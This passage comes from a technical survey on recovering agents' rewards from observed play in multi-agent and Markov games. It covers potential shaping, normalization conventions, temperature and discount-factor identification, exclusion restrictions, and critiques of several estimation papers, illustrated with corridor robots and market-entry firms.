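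In the corridor, let φ be 0 for the clear state and −4 for the jammed state, with γ = 0.9. True shaping subtracts 3.6 from a robot's reward at the step when both robots go and cause a jam. The averaged version subtracts 1.98 every time the robot goes in the clear corridor, because the other robot goes 55% of the time. Neither change affects the robot's behaviour in the observed equilibrium. If the other robot starts to wait whenever the corridor is clear, there are no more jams. The robot then goes 88% of the time under true shaping, as it would under its original reward. Under the averaged version, it goes only about half the time, because going still lowers its reward by 1.98.

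### Rewards for what the others do

An agent may also care about what the others do in a way that has nothing to do with its own action. Suppose two firms each decide once whether to run an advertising campaign. A campaign costs the firm that runs it 1 more than it brings in, and changes the other firm's profit by b. Whatever the other firm does, running a campaign is worth 1 less than not running one, so at τ = 1 each firm runs one 27% of the time. The number b has no effect on this. But it makes a great difference to how well the firms do:

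| Effect on the other firm (b) | Each firm's profit if both run campaigns | Each firm's profit if neither does | How the firms' interests are related |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Both would gain if both ran campaigns |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | One firm's gain is always the other's loss |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | The firms always have equal profits |

Game theorists call terms like this nonstrategic. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) splits any one-shot game into a part that acts like a common interest, a conflict part and a nonstrategic part. The nonstrategic part has no effect on the equilibria but is fundamental to their efficiency. According to *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025), the difference between two games is nonstrategic exactly when a player who changes action alone always gains the same amount in both. Soft best responses in a one-shot game depend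 only on those gains, so an observer could watch a firm face every possible opponent and still learn nothing about b.

This is generally not true of Markov games. Let g(s,a_−i) be a reward that depends on the state and on the other agents' actions. Against fixed opponents, its average in each state, ḡ(s), is the same for all of agent i's actions, so it does not affect the comparison between their immediate rewards. But an agent that can influence the next state can steer towards states where ḡ is high.

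Suppose one robot in the corridor earns an extra 2 whenever the *other* robot goes while the corridor is clear. If it cares only about the current step, its behaviour doesn't change. If γ = 0.9 and the other robot keeps to its observed policy, it has a reason to prevent jams and end them quickly, because the bonus averages 1.1 per step in the clear corridor and zero in a jam. It then goes 34% of the time in the clear corridor, down from 55%, and 27% in the jammed corridor, down from 46%. Its observed behaviour would therefore rule out the bonus if the rest of its reward were known.

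The split into shaping and zero-average terms gives the exact condition for g to be invisible. Its average ḡ must have the shaping form for some Φ, so

ḡ(s) = γE[Φ(s')|s,a_i] − Φ(s) for every action a_i.

The left-hand side doesn't depend on a_i, so the expected value of Φ in the next state can't depend on a_i either. This holds automatically if agent i can't influence the next state. In the corridor, each robot can influence the next state from both states, so Φ has to be the same in both, and g is invisible only if its average is the same whether the corridor is clear or jammed. Opponent-only terms add no free dimensions, because each invisible one is already a shaping term plus a zero-average term.

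An opponent-only term that doesn't affect behaviour in the observed equilibrium can still affect it when the opponent's policy changes. Subtracting 1.1 from the robot's reward in the clear corridor means that it gains 0.9 when the other robot goes and loses 1.1 when the other waits. At the observed rate of 55%, these average to zero, so the robot behaves as it did before the bonus. But if the other robot always goes in the clear corridor and behaves as usual in a jam, the first robot goes in the clear corridor 39% of the time without the extra term and only 13% with it, because the term makes the clear corridor more attractive than a jam.

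### Are the agents opposed?

In a zero-sum Markov game, two agents' rewards add up to zero for every state and joint action. If we shape them with separate potentials Φ_1 and Φ_2, their rewards add up to

γE[Φ_1(s') + Φ_2(s')|s,a] − Φ_1(s) − Φ_2(s),

which is zero everywhere only if Φ_2 = −Φ_1. Any other choice gives a game that is not zero-sum but has all the same equilibria.

For example, the two robots could play a zero-sum game in the corridor, with the same rules about jams. Suppose the second robot's reward is then shaped with a potential of 0 for the clear state and 10 for the jammed state, while the first robot's reward stays the same. With γ = 0.9, the two rewards now add up to 9 at the step that causes a jam, −1 at each step that prolongs it and −10 at the step that ends it. Someone who saw only the 9 would conclude that the robots share an interest in jams.

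Later losses cancel any gain from the added rewards. The discounted sum of these rewards is 0 from the clear state and −10 from the jammed state, whatever the robots do. Because the starting state fixes this total, one robot can still increase its discounted reward only at the other's expense. With separate shaping, the robots' rewards no longer sum to zero at each step, but their interests still conflict. Checking whether the agents' total discounted rewards have the same sum under every joint policy is therefore a better test of opposition than adding up their rewards at each step.

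Adding a term that averages to zero over the other player's actions can turn opposed rewards into identical ones without changing the observed play. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ, and the second has the opposite rewards. At any temperature, both choose heads half the time in the QRE. If the second player also wanted to match, this play would still be a QRE. The second player's reward changes by +2 for a match and −2 for a mismatch, which averages to zero for each of that player's actions because the first player chooses heads half the time. Observing this play therefore cannot establish whether the players' rewards are opposed or identical.

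In matching pennies, a change in the first player's behaviour would reveal whether the second player wants to match or differ. If the first player chose heads three times out of four, then at τ = 1 the second player would choose heads 73% of the time if they wanted to match and 27% of the time if they wanted to differ. With the two advertising firms, a change in one firm's behaviour would not reveal whether b is 1 or −1. The firms are exact opponents when b = 1 and have identical interests when b = −1, but in both cases each firm responds in the same way to anything the other might do.

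Villin and Dimitrakakis describe this kind of variation with an altruism level, the weight an agent gives to the others' intrinsic rewards. In their model, a group of n agents plays a zero-sum game if everyone's level is −1 and a fully cooperative one if everyone's level is n − 1. For the firms, these levels correspond to b = 1 and b = −1. Since the others' intrinsic rewards depend only on the state and the others' own actions, altruism in this model is an opponent-only term. It can't affect behaviour in a one-shot game, but it can in a Markov game if an altruistic agent can steer towards states in which the others do well.

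Researchers who want to recover the reward in a competitive game therefore have to assume that the players' rewards are opposite, as *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* does. Shaping must then use opposite potentials for the two players, which leaves one free function of the state instead of two. The paper still calls a reward "identified" if it reproduces the observed equilibrium, even when other rewards do too.

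## Normalizing the level, the scale and the discount factor

To assign a number to an agent's reward, an observer has to choose one of the many potentials Φ_i that fit the data. The formulas so far also treat the temperature τ_i and the discount factor γ as known, but in practice an observer rarely knows either. Economists usually fix all three by convention, setting one action's reward to zero, giving the noise a standard scale and picking a γ such as 0.95. The choice of convention doesn't affect some predictions but greatly changes others.

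### Setting one action's reward to zero

The usual way to choose a potential is to pick a reference action for each agent, called action 0, and set the reward for that action to zero in every state, whatever the other agents do. The reference action is normally staying out of the market for a firm, and could be waiting for a robot in the corridor.

Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2009), in *Nonparametric and Semiparametric Analysis of a Dynamic Discrete Game*, show why this is enough to fix each agent's averaged rewards. Since the reference action earns nothing now, its whole value lies in the future, so Q_i(s,0) = γE[V_i(s')|s,0]. The equation τ_i log π_i = Q_i − V_i, applied to the reference action in the next state, gives V_i(s') = Q_i(s',0) − τ_i log π_i(0|s'). Substituting this into the first equation leaves

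Q_i(s,0) = γE[ Q_i(s',0) − τ_i log π_i(0|s') | s, 0 ].

The observer knows everything in this equation except the function Q_i(·,0). If two guesses for it differ by at most d in any state, putting them into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γd, because averaging can't increase the difference and γ shrinks it. Repeating the step brings any two guesses together, so the equation has exactly one solution. The solution gives V_i, and the averaged-reward formula then gives the rewards for the other actions.

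In the shared corridor with γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, this method gives values of 7.99 for the clear state and 7.68 for the jammed state. The averaged reward for going is then 0.35 in the clear state and 0 in the jammed state. Both are correct because waiting earns nothing in this game.

The convention sets four of each robot's eight rewards to zero. Behaviour gives two equations for the other four, which leaves two degrees of freedom, so Bajari and colleagues need exclusion restrictions to identify the rewards.

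What happens if the reference action's true reward is not zero? Let Φ be the true value function minus the one the observer recovers. Subtracting the two versions of the equation for V_i gives

Φ(s) = r̄_i(s,0) + γE[Φ(s')|s,0].

So Φ(s) is the discounted total reward that the agent would actually collect by taking the reference action forever while the others kept to their policies. The observer's mistake about the reference action also shifts the averaged reward inferred for every other action by γE[Φ(s')|s,a_i] − Φ(s).

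### When the choice of zero matters

Suppose, for example, that a single firm decides each year whether to be in a market. It earns 1 for each year in the market, pays 4 to enter and receives a scrap value of 3 for its equipment when it leaves. An observer who sets the reward for being out to zero in every state removes the scrap value. Here Φ is 3 if the firm was in the market last year and 0 if it wasn't. With γ = 0.9, the observer recovers a yearly profit of 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 3 = 0.7 instead of 1, and an entry cost of 1 instead of 4.

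Both sets of rewards fit the firm's behaviour. At τ = 1 it enters in 58% of the years that it starts outside the market, and stays in 79% of the years that it starts inside. They don't always agree about what it would do in new circumstances:

| Change | Entry rate under the true rewards | Entry rate with the scrap value set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 58% |
| The government pays firms 1 to enter | 67% | 67% |
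| The entry cost doubles | 29% | 50% |
| γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 21% | 50% |

The subsidy adds the same amount to both versions of the reward for entering, so their difference is still potential shaping and the predictions agree. Doubling the entry cost subtracts 4 from one version and only 1 from the other, which changes their difference. Lowering γ does not change the rewards, but their difference no longer has the shaping form. Changing the transition law has the same effect. Removing one of an agent's actions does not, because shaping never affects the comparison between the remaining actions.

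Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give a general framework for sorting predictions in this way, with examples of both kinds from firm entry and agricultural land use. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, report that behaviour determines only a narrow set of counterfactual predictions, and they derive bounds for quantities such as average welfare in the other cases. An observer who doubts the chosen zero is better off with bounds like these than with a single number that depends on that choice.

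Some facts about rewards don't depend on any convention. In the example, the firm's log-odds of being in the market are 1.32 if it was in last year and 0.32 if it was out. They differ by exactly 1, which is the entry cost minus the scrap value, or the part of the entry cost that the firm can't recover. Expected future payoffs cancel in this comparison because they depend on this year's choice but not on last year's, so the calculation requires neither γ nor the firm's other profits. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018), in *Joint analysis of the discount factor and payoff parameters*, extend it to several levels of investment and to games, and credit Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014) with the result for entry and exit.

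Komarova and colleagues also show how wrongly setting a payoff to zero changes the other estimates in a game. They simulated two firms that each earn 1.2 a year when alone in a market and lose 1.2 when both are in it, with an entry cost of 0.2, a scrap value of 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The formula for Φ predicts that an observer who sets the scrap value to zero will estimate a monopoly profit of 1.19 and an entry cost of 0.1. Over 10,000 simulated datasets with 10,000 observations each, the average estimates from one of the game's equilibria were 1.190 and 0.101.

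Games are harder than this example suggests. In *On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2017) argue that behaviour in a game fails to determine counterfactual predictions even where it would determine them for a single agent. Zero-average terms may be one reason, since even a subsidy to one firm changes its rivals' policies.

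The zero convention can introduce such a term. Suppose a robot's reward is −1 for every step in a jam, whatever the robots do, and the other robot goes half the time. With waiting as the reference action, Φ is 0 for the clear corridor and −1/(1 − 0.45) ≈ −1.82 for a jam. Shaping with this Φ changes the reward for waiting in a jam from −1 to −0.82 if the other robot goes and to +0.82 if it waits. These average to zero, but to make both zero, the observer also has to add a zero-average term. If the other robot later starts to wait in every jam, the normalized reward for waiting is then too low by 0.82. This problem doesn't arise in the two-firm market, because neither a firm's scrap value nor its own status next year depends on what its rival does.

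### Why rewards have no common scale

If we multiply agent i's rewards and temperature by the same positive number k, its entropy bonus also scales by k, and so do V_i and every Q_i. The soft best response depends only on Q_i/τ_i, which doesn't change, so the agent plays the same way against any opponents in any environment. We can therefore identify only the ratio r_i/τ_i from behaviour, not r_i and τ_i separately.

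Each agent has its own k. If one robot cares ten times as much as the other about getting through the corridor but is also ten times as noisy, the two will behave identically. An observer therefore can't tell from their play which robot loses more in a jam, or which policy gives the larger total reward. Bajari and colleagues assume shocks of a standard size, which amounts to setting τ_i = 1 for everyone. That is harmless for predicting behaviour, but it measures each agent's reward in units of that agent's own noise, so adding up the rewards gives less weight to agents who choose more noisily. The same problem affects any estimate of how much weight one agent gives to another's reward.

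Comparisons between outcomes for a single agent don't depend on k. For example, if going alone is worth twice as much to a robot as some other outcome, with both measured relative to waiting, it is still worth twice as much when k changes.

We can set the missing unit with a reward of known size. Suppose we charge an agent a fee of 1 for an action in a one-step choice, while the others keep their policies fixed, and its log-odds of taking the action fall by 0.5. The fee lowers the log-odds by 1/τ_i, so τ_i = 2 in units of the fee. We can then express the agent's other rewards in the same units and predict its response to a larger fee. We can compare rewards between agents only if we also assume that the fee matters equally to each of them, which we can't check from their choices.

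### Estimating the temperature along with the reward

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* recovers rewards in zero-sum games, assuming the observer knows τ. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) instead assumes that the observer knows the overall size of the reward.

In their one-shot game, the first player has m actions, the second has n, and both have the same unknown temperature τ. The payoff for a pair of actions is a weighted sum of d known features, φ(a,b)·θ, where the vector θ holds the unknown weights. Stacking the two players' m + n − 2 equations gives

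Xθ = τy.

Each row of X contains the difference in features between two actions, averaged over the opponent's play, and y contains the log-ratios of choice probabilities. Virk and colleagues call the problem bilinear and note that such problems are generally hard to solve, but this one is easier because X and y come directly from the data and the equations are linear in θ and τ together. The only obstacle is that if θ and τ solve the equations, so do kθ and kτ. Fixing the length of the weight vector at a known value, ‖θ‖ = C, removes this ambiguity.

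Virk and colleagues prove that play then determines θ and τ uniquely if and only if two conditions hold:

- X has rank d, so that no change in the weights leaves all the expected advantages unchanged.
- y is not zero, so that at least one player does not choose evenly among its actions.

If the rank condition holds, the equations have one solution for θ/τ. Since θ must have length C, this solution must have length C/τ, which determines τ. If play is uniform, the solution is zero, and no temperature can give θ length C. The rank condition requires d ≤ m + n − 2.

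The estimator follows the same steps, using observed frequencies in place of the probabilities. It finds θ/τ by least squares, divides C by the length of that vector to get τ, and multiplies the vector by τ to get θ. With N observations the errors shrink in proportion to 1/√N, though the guarantee weakens if some action is rare or X is close to losing rank. When the rank condition fails, Virk and colleagues instead construct a set of pairs (θ, τ) that nearly satisfy the equations. With high probability this set contains every feasible pair, provided the observer can put an upper limit on τ.

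If the observer has the wrong C, the estimates of τ and θ are both wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights of the features are right. Virk and colleagues checked this in games with 20 actions per player and 8 features, with C set to between a tenth and ten times its true value. The error in the direction of θ stayed low across this range.

They also compared their method with one that fixes τ in advance, in random games with 10 actions per player, 5 features, τ = 2 and ‖θ‖ = 1. Each entry is an average over 50 trials of 10,000 observations:

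| Method | Temperature used | Error in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Known length of θ | Estimated | 0.12 |
| Known temperature | 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Wrong temperature | 1 | 0.50 |
| Wrong temperature | 4 | 1.04 |

Nearly all of the error in the last two rows of the table comes from the wrong scale, since halving a vector of length 1 produces an error of 0.5 and doubling it produces an error of 1. The method in the first row avoids this error because Virk and colleagues gave it the true length. They take the table as strong support for estimating the temperature. The comparison shows, however, that knowing the size of the reward is as useful as knowing the temperature, and that an observer who knows neither is no better off than before.

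For Markov games, Virk and colleagues place both assumptions on the Q-function instead of the reward. They assume that Q is a weighted sum of known features, with weights of known length, and the observer stacks the equations from all states. The rank condition then allows a solution for θ/τ and also fixes the level. Potential shaping adds a number to Q that depends only on the state. If the features could represent such a number, it would cancel from every row of X and the rank would fall below d. The choice of features therefore replaces the reference action. It is more demanding, because Q depends on the transition law, the discount factor and both players' policies, and it is hard to see how anyone would know the length of its weights before knowing the reward.

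In simulations with 8 states, 5 actions per player and γ = 0.9, the errors in θ, τ and the reward again shrank at about the predicted rate, and estimating the transition law from the data made little difference. The simulations satisfied the assumptions by construction, because Virk and colleagues drew the Q-function first and computed the reward from it.

### When opposed players reveal their relative temperatures

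Virk and colleagues give both players the same temperature. Suppose instead that the players have temperatures τ_1 and τ_2, and that player 2 pays player 1 the amount M(a,b) when they choose actions a and b. Because both players' payoffs come from the same table, one might expect their play to show which of them is noisier.

With an unrestricted table, it doesn't. Let μ(a) and ν(b) be the observed probabilities, pick any two positive temperatures, and set

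M(a,b) = τ_1 log μ(a) − τ_2 log ν(b).

Whatever player 2 does, player 1's advantage from playing a over a' is τ_1 log[μ(a)/μ(a')], which is the value needed to explain its behaviour. The same holds for player 2, so the observed behaviour is consistent with every ratio of temperatures.

The ratio may become recoverable if the observer can restrict the table to weighted sums of known features. Play determines τ_1/τ_2 if and only if no choice of weights, at the observed frequencies, both gives player 1 expected advantages equal to its log-ratios and leaves player 2 indifferent between all its actions. If such weights existed, adding a small multiple of them to the true weights would keep the observed play a QRE, with a higher τ_1 and the same τ_2. Conversely, if two solutions had different ratios, subtracting a multiple of one from the other could cancel τ_2, and rescaling the result would give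 such weights.

For example, let player 2 pay player 1 three units if both choose heads, one unit if both choose tails and nothing otherwise. The observer knows these proportions but not how much a unit is worth. Player 1 chooses heads 58.7% of the time and player 2 33.8%. To player 1, heads is worth 4 × 0.338 − 1 ≈ 0.35 units more than tails, and the log-odds of heads are also 0.35, so a unit is worth τ_1. To player 2, heads is worth 1 − 4 × 0.587 ≈ −1.35 units more than tails, and the log-odds are −0.67, so a unit is worth τ_2/2. Player 2's temperature is therefore twice player 1's.

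This apparent comparison between agents depends on the assumption that a unit lost by one player matters as much as a unit gained by the other. If player 2 cared twice as much about each unit and were also twice as noisy, neither player's behaviour would change.

### Choosing or estimating the discount factor

The averaged-reward formula has a solution for every γ, so an observer who picks the wrong one recovers different rewards that still fit the behaviour perfectly. Setting a reference action's reward to zero doesn't rule out any γ, since the contraction equation also has a solution for every γ. For the firm that enters 58% of the time and stays 79% of the time, with the scrap value set to zero, the recovered entry cost is 1 for every γ, but the recovered yearly profit is 1.32 − 0.69γ. The firm could be earning 1.32 a year and ignoring the future (γ = 0), or earning 0.70 a year with γ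 = 0.9.

For this reason, most empirical studies assume a value for γ. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, put the usual range at 0.9 to 0.99 a year and cite several studies whose estimates of γ are below 0.9.

In the example, if the firm's accounts show a yearly profit of 0.70, then γ must be 0.9. In general, the observer can recover γ when they know enough about the rewards that the behaviour gives more equations than there are unknown payoff parameters.

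Komarova and colleagues turn this idea into a method for rewards that are weighted sums of known terms. They fix a candidate γ, which makes the gap between predicted and observed differences in Q-values linear in the weights, and fit the weights by least squares. They repeat this over a grid of values between 0 and 1 and choose the γ with the smallest misfit. The data identify γ if only the true value brings the misfit to zero. In practice, this can be checked by plotting the misfit against γ. If the curve is flat at the bottom, the values of γ along the flat stretch fit the data equally well.

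The estimate of γ doesn't depend on the scrap value the observer assumes. At each candidate γ, changing the assumed scrap value changes the other estimated payoffs in a way that leaves the fit unchanged. In the two-firm simulations, where the true γ was 0.9, the average estimate from 10,000 observations was 0.90 whether the scrap value was set to 0, 0.1 (its true value) or 0.2. But the method needs a lot of data. With only 100 observations, the average estimate was 0.82 and the standard deviation was 0.27.

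Komarova and colleagues then applied the method to American cement producers, which choose each year whether to operate and at which of five capacity levels. They estimated γ at 0.96 for 1980–1990, with a standard error of 0.08, and at 0.94 for 1991–1998, with a standard error of 0.16. The later estimate is compatible with any value above about 0.6, so it is only a weak check on the values economists usually assume.

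Hao and colleagues replace the weighted sum with weaker assumptions about the shape of the payoffs. For example, an observer might assume that the cost of entering a market is the same whether demand is high or low. Each such equality becomes a polynomial equation in γ whose degree is at most the number of states, so unless it holds for every γ, only a limited number of values satisfy it. In a numerical example with 18 states and a true γ of 0.95, assuming a constant entry cost was enough to identify the true value. Inequalities gave ranges instead. Assuming that profit rises with productivity left values from 0.1 to 0.95, and assuming concavity left values from 0.69 to 0.95.

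These calculations also set the reference action's reward to zero, which Hao and colleagues warn is "not innocuous". If the scrap value is set to zero, the recovered entry cost is the true entry cost minus the true scrap value. If the true scrap value rises with demand, the recovered entry cost will vary with demand even though the true entry cost is constant, and the observer will get the wrong γ.

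Komarova and colleagues give every player in a game the same discount factor. Hao and colleagues allow each firm its own, and show that assumptions common in applied work can identify these discount factors. One such assumption is that a firm's profit doesn't depend on what its rivals did last year, and another is that its entry cost doesn't depend on what they do now. Discount factors, unlike rewards, have no units, so an observer who recovers one for each firm can tell which firm is more patient.

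## Assumptions about rewards that make them recoverable

Setting one action's reward to zero determines an agent's averaged rewards but not how the reward depends on the other agents' actions. When two firms decide each year whether to be in a market, each firm's reward consists of 16 numbers, but its behaviour gives 4 equations. More data from the same equilibrium only makes the estimates in those 4 equations more precise. To recover the rest, the observer has to assume something about the reward itself.

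### Variables that affect only the others

An averaged reward weights agent i's rewards by the other agents' choice probabilities. An observer can recover the individual rewards from several averages of them with different weights, but not from just one. An exclusion restriction is the assumption that some observed variable changes how the other agents play, and therefore the weights, without changing agent i's rewards.

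Bajari and colleagues divide the state into a part s_i that may affect firm i's reward and a part s_−i that may not. A rival's local wages could belong to s_−i. They affect whether the rival opens a shop, but once we know whether it has opened one, its wage bill makes no difference to what firm i earns. The averaged reward is then

r̄_i(s_i,s_−i,a_i) = Σ π_−i(a_−i|s_i,s_−i) r_i(s_i,a_i,a_−i).

With n firms and K + 1 actions each, there are (K + 1)^(n−1) unknown rewards for each s_i and a_i, one for each combination of the others' actions. Only the probabilities on the right-hand side depend on s_−i, so each value of s_−i adds an equation in the same unknowns. The observer therefore needs at least (K + 1)^(n−1) values of s_−i that occur together with s_i. Bajari and colleagues prove that behaviour identifies all of firm i's rewards if the resulting equations are linearly independent and the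 reference action's reward is zero.

They compare this to a linear regression in which the averaged reward is the dependent variable, the others' choice probabilities are the regressors, and the rewards are the coefficients. Dynamic games need only one more step than one-shot games. The observer first subtracts the value of future play from the Q-values to get the averaged rewards, then runs the same regression.

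Suppose a firm earns 2 a year when it is alone in the market and −1 when both firms are in, and pays 1 to enter if it was out last year. The state records where both firms were last year. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, this game has the following QRE:

| Firm last year | Rival last year | How often the firm is in | How often the rival is in | Firm's averaged reward for being in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out | Out | 60.2% | 60.2% | −0.81 |
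| Out | In | 31.6% | 92.3% | −1.77 |
| In | Out | 92.3% | 31.6% | 1.05 |
| In | In | 72.4% | 72.4% | −0.17 |

An observer who knows γ and τ, and sets the reward for being out to zero, can compute the last column from the frequencies. The rival's status last year is the excluded variable. It changes how likely the rival is to be in the market now, but the firm's entry cost depends only on the firm's own status. Let x be the reward for being in when the rival is out, and y the reward when the rival is in. For a firm that was out last year, the first two rows give

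0.398x + 0.602y = −0.81

0.077x + 0.923y = −1.77

The solution is x = 1 and y = −2, which are the monopoly and duopoly profits minus the entry cost. For a firm already in the market, the last two rows give x = 2 and y = −1, which are the profits themselves. The observer has therefore recovered both profits and the entry cost, which is 1.

Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler's Proposition 3 covers any linear restrictions on a firm's payoffs, including these. When the restrictions are added to the equations from behaviour, the combined system has only one solution if it has as many independent equations as the firm has payoffs. Their two examples are that a firm's payoff doesn't depend on its rivals' state variables, and that the payoff from action 0 is known. In the two-firm game, the first restriction leaves 8 of the firm's 16 payoffs free, and the second reduces that to 4, which is the number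 of equations from behaviour. In general, if each firm's own state variable takes L values, there are enough equations under both restrictions when L is at least K + 1.

Even with enough equations, they are independent only if the rivals respond to the excluded variable. If the rival in the example were equally likely to be in the market whatever it did last year, the two equations for x and y would be identical. If its response were weak, a small error in an averaged reward would become a large error in x − y, which is the difference between two averaged rewards divided by the difference between two of the rival's probabilities. For a firm that was out, the probabilities differ by 0.32, so an error of 0.05 in one averaged reward becomes an error of 0.16 in x − y. If they differed by only 0.01, the error in x − y would be 5.

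With more than one rival, the excluded variables also have to change the rivals' action probabilities separately. Suppose a firm has two rivals that always enter with the same probability q. The weights on the four combinations of their actions are (1 − q)², q(1 − q), q(1 − q) and q². The middle two are equal at every q, so varying q cannot separate the firm's reward when only the first rival is in from its reward when only the second is. The observer could assume that the firm cares only about how many rivals are in, which leaves three unknowns instead of four. This assumption helps more as the number of firms grows. With five firms and two actions, identification without it needs 16 values of the excluded variables for each s_i, while a firm that cares only about the number of rivals has 5 unknowns.

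The exclusion may be false. A rival that was in the market last year might have loyal customers, which would reduce the firm's sales this year. In the two-firm game, the data can't rule this out, because the observer has used every equation to recover the reward and has none left to test the exclusion. The frequencies in the table are equally consistent with a reward that doesn't depend on whether the rival is in the market *now*, but is lower if the rival was there last year, by 0.96 for a firm that was out and 1.22 for a firm that was in.

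These two explanations predict different entry rates if a regulator permanently bans the rival. Under the original rewards, a firm that is out will enter 86% of the time. Under the loyal-customer rewards, it will enter 63% of the time once the rival has been gone for a year. An excluded variable with more than two values would provide a test, since the extra equations must be consistent with the others.

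### Opposed players and a few payoff parameters

Exclusion restrictions require a suitable state variable. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* instead assumes that the game is zero-sum and that payoffs are linear in a few unknown weights. In a one-shot game, player 2 pays player 1 the amount φ(a,b)·θ when they choose actions a and b. With m actions for player 1 and n for player 2, their observed choice probabilities μ and ν give the same m + n − 2 equations, Xθ = τy, that Virk and colleagues use. Here the observer knows τ, so the d weights in θ are unique if and only if X has rank d, which requires d ≤ m + n − 2. Because the game is zero-sum, the same θ appears in both players' equations, so each player's behaviour helps to identify the other's payoffs.

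For example, suppose player 2 pays θ_1 if both players choose heads, θ_2 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. At τ = 1, the observer sees player 1 choose heads 51.1% of the time and player 2 choose heads 26.1% of the time. The equations for players 1 and 2 are

0.261θ_1 − 0.739θ_2 = 0.043

0.511θ_1 − 0.489θ_2 = 1.043

and their solution is θ_1 = 3 and θ_2 = 1. But if the true weights were equal, both players would choose heads half the time, and each equation would reduce to θ_1 = θ_2. The observer would then have no idea whether the players were competing for 1 or for 100. Whether the rank condition holds depends on the equilibrium as well as the features, so the observer has to check it after seeing the data.

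If the rank condition fails, the paper estimates a set of weights instead of a single vector. It estimates μ and ν by the observed frequencies, puts them into the equations and keeps every θ whose squared misfit is at most a threshold κ and whose length is below a known limit. The length limit keeps the set bounded, since otherwise the observer could move arbitrarily far in a direction that behaviour doesn't reveal. The threshold has to be large enough for the set to contain every feasible θ with high probability, and it can shrink in proportion to 1/N as the number of observations N grows. The distance between the estimated set and the true one then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. (The distance here is the furthest that any point in one set lies from the nearest point of the other.)

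The simulations cover one game where the rank condition holds and one where it fails, each with 100 repetitions at sample sizes from 1,000 to 1 million. In the first game, one player has 4 actions, the other has 6, and there are 2 weights. The errors in the estimated weights and payoff table fall at about the predicted rate. In the second game, each player has 6 actions and there are 6 weights. The 10 equations outnumber the weights, but the rank condition fails, and the estimated weights don't approach the true ones even with a million observations. The QRE they predict does approach the true QRE, so reproducing the observed play is not evidence that a recovered reward is correct.

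Extra equations offer a partial check on the assumptions. The first game has 8 equations for 2 weights. If the observer has left out an important feature, or the players aren't opposed, usually no θ will satisfy all 8. The check can't detect a wrong temperature, because doubling τ doubles θ. It also disappears as the observer adds features to make the model more realistic, since each new weight leaves one fewer extra equation.

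### The Markov version and what it identifies

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* extends this method to Markov games with a fixed number of steps H, where the rewards and transition law may change from step to step. It assumes that the reward, the transition probabilities and the Q-function at step h are all weighted sums of the same d features φ(s,a,b). Its value function adds a player's own entropy bonus and subtracts the opponent's, which keeps the regularized game zero-sum. Under the convention used so far, where each agent receives only its own bonus, player 1's reward would be lower than the paper's by τ times the entropy of player 2's policy. An observer can compute this difference from the policies.

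What behaviour identifies directly is Q. The log-ratios from all states at step h give |S|(m + n − 2) equations for the weights of Q_h. The observer then calculates the reward from

r_h(s,a,b) = Q_h(s,a,b) − γE[V_{h+1}(s')|s,a,b],

using an estimate of the transition law and the value function that follows from Q_{h+1} and the observed policies. The paper states that r_h is unique if and only if the rank condition holds at step h and every later step. But the formula uses only Q_h and Q_{h+1}, so later steps have no bearing on r_h.

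A more serious problem is that the rank condition can never hold under the paper's own assumption about transitions. If each transition probability is a weighted sum of the features, then so is the sum of these probabilities over all next states, which is always 1. Some weighted sum of the features is therefore constant. Adding its weights to those of Q_h raises every entry of Q_h by the same amount, which leaves every comparison between actions unchanged. So the rank is at most d − 1, and an observer can at best recover Q_h, and hence r_h, up to a constant at each step.

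Such a constant is harmless, since the players receive it whatever they do. An offset that varies by state would matter much more, because it would bring back potential shaping. The features rule this out only if every weighted sum of them that depends on the state alone is constant. An observer who gives every combination of state and actions its own feature has assumed nothing about Q, so recovers no more than before.

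The unidentified constant may explain a pattern in the paper's simulation of a Markov game with 4 states, 5 actions per player and 6 steps:

| Sample size | Average error in the reward | Average error in the predicted policies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

The policy error falls by a factor of 2.9 when the sample grows tenfold, close to the 3.2 that a 1/√N rate would give. The reward error falls by a factor of only 1.7, and by 8% over the last doubling. All four reward errors lie within 0.01 of 1.33 + 11,300/N, a curve that levels off at 1.33. Four points are too few to establish the limit, but the reward error doesn't appear to be converging to zero. The paper describes the results as confirming that the method is statistically consistent, but they support this only for the policies, not the rewards.

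The paper's theorems concern the distance between the estimated and true sets of feasible rewards, which can shrink even when many rewards are feasible. With T observed episodes, this distance falls in proportion to 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on the worst-case error holds only if the players visit every state with probability at least C at every step and T is at least 16·max(m,n)·log(4HS/δ)/(Cξ²), where S is the number of states, ξ is the probability of the rarest action and δ is a small allowed probability of failure. In a game of the size above, with C = 0.1, ξ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2.4 million episodes. Predictions of the policies in the simulations were good with far fewer episodes, so the bound is probably very cautious.

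The paper also fits the policies by maximum likelihood, assuming that they too depend on a small number of parameters. An observer can then learn about rare states from common ones, so the players don't need to visit every state. The guarantee here covers the average error over the states the players visit, so the estimated reward in a state they almost never reach could still be badly wrong.

### Rewards that add up across agents

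Freihaut and Ramponi consider two-player games in which player 1's reward separates into a part for each player's action:

r_1(s,a,b) = f(s,a) + g(s,b).

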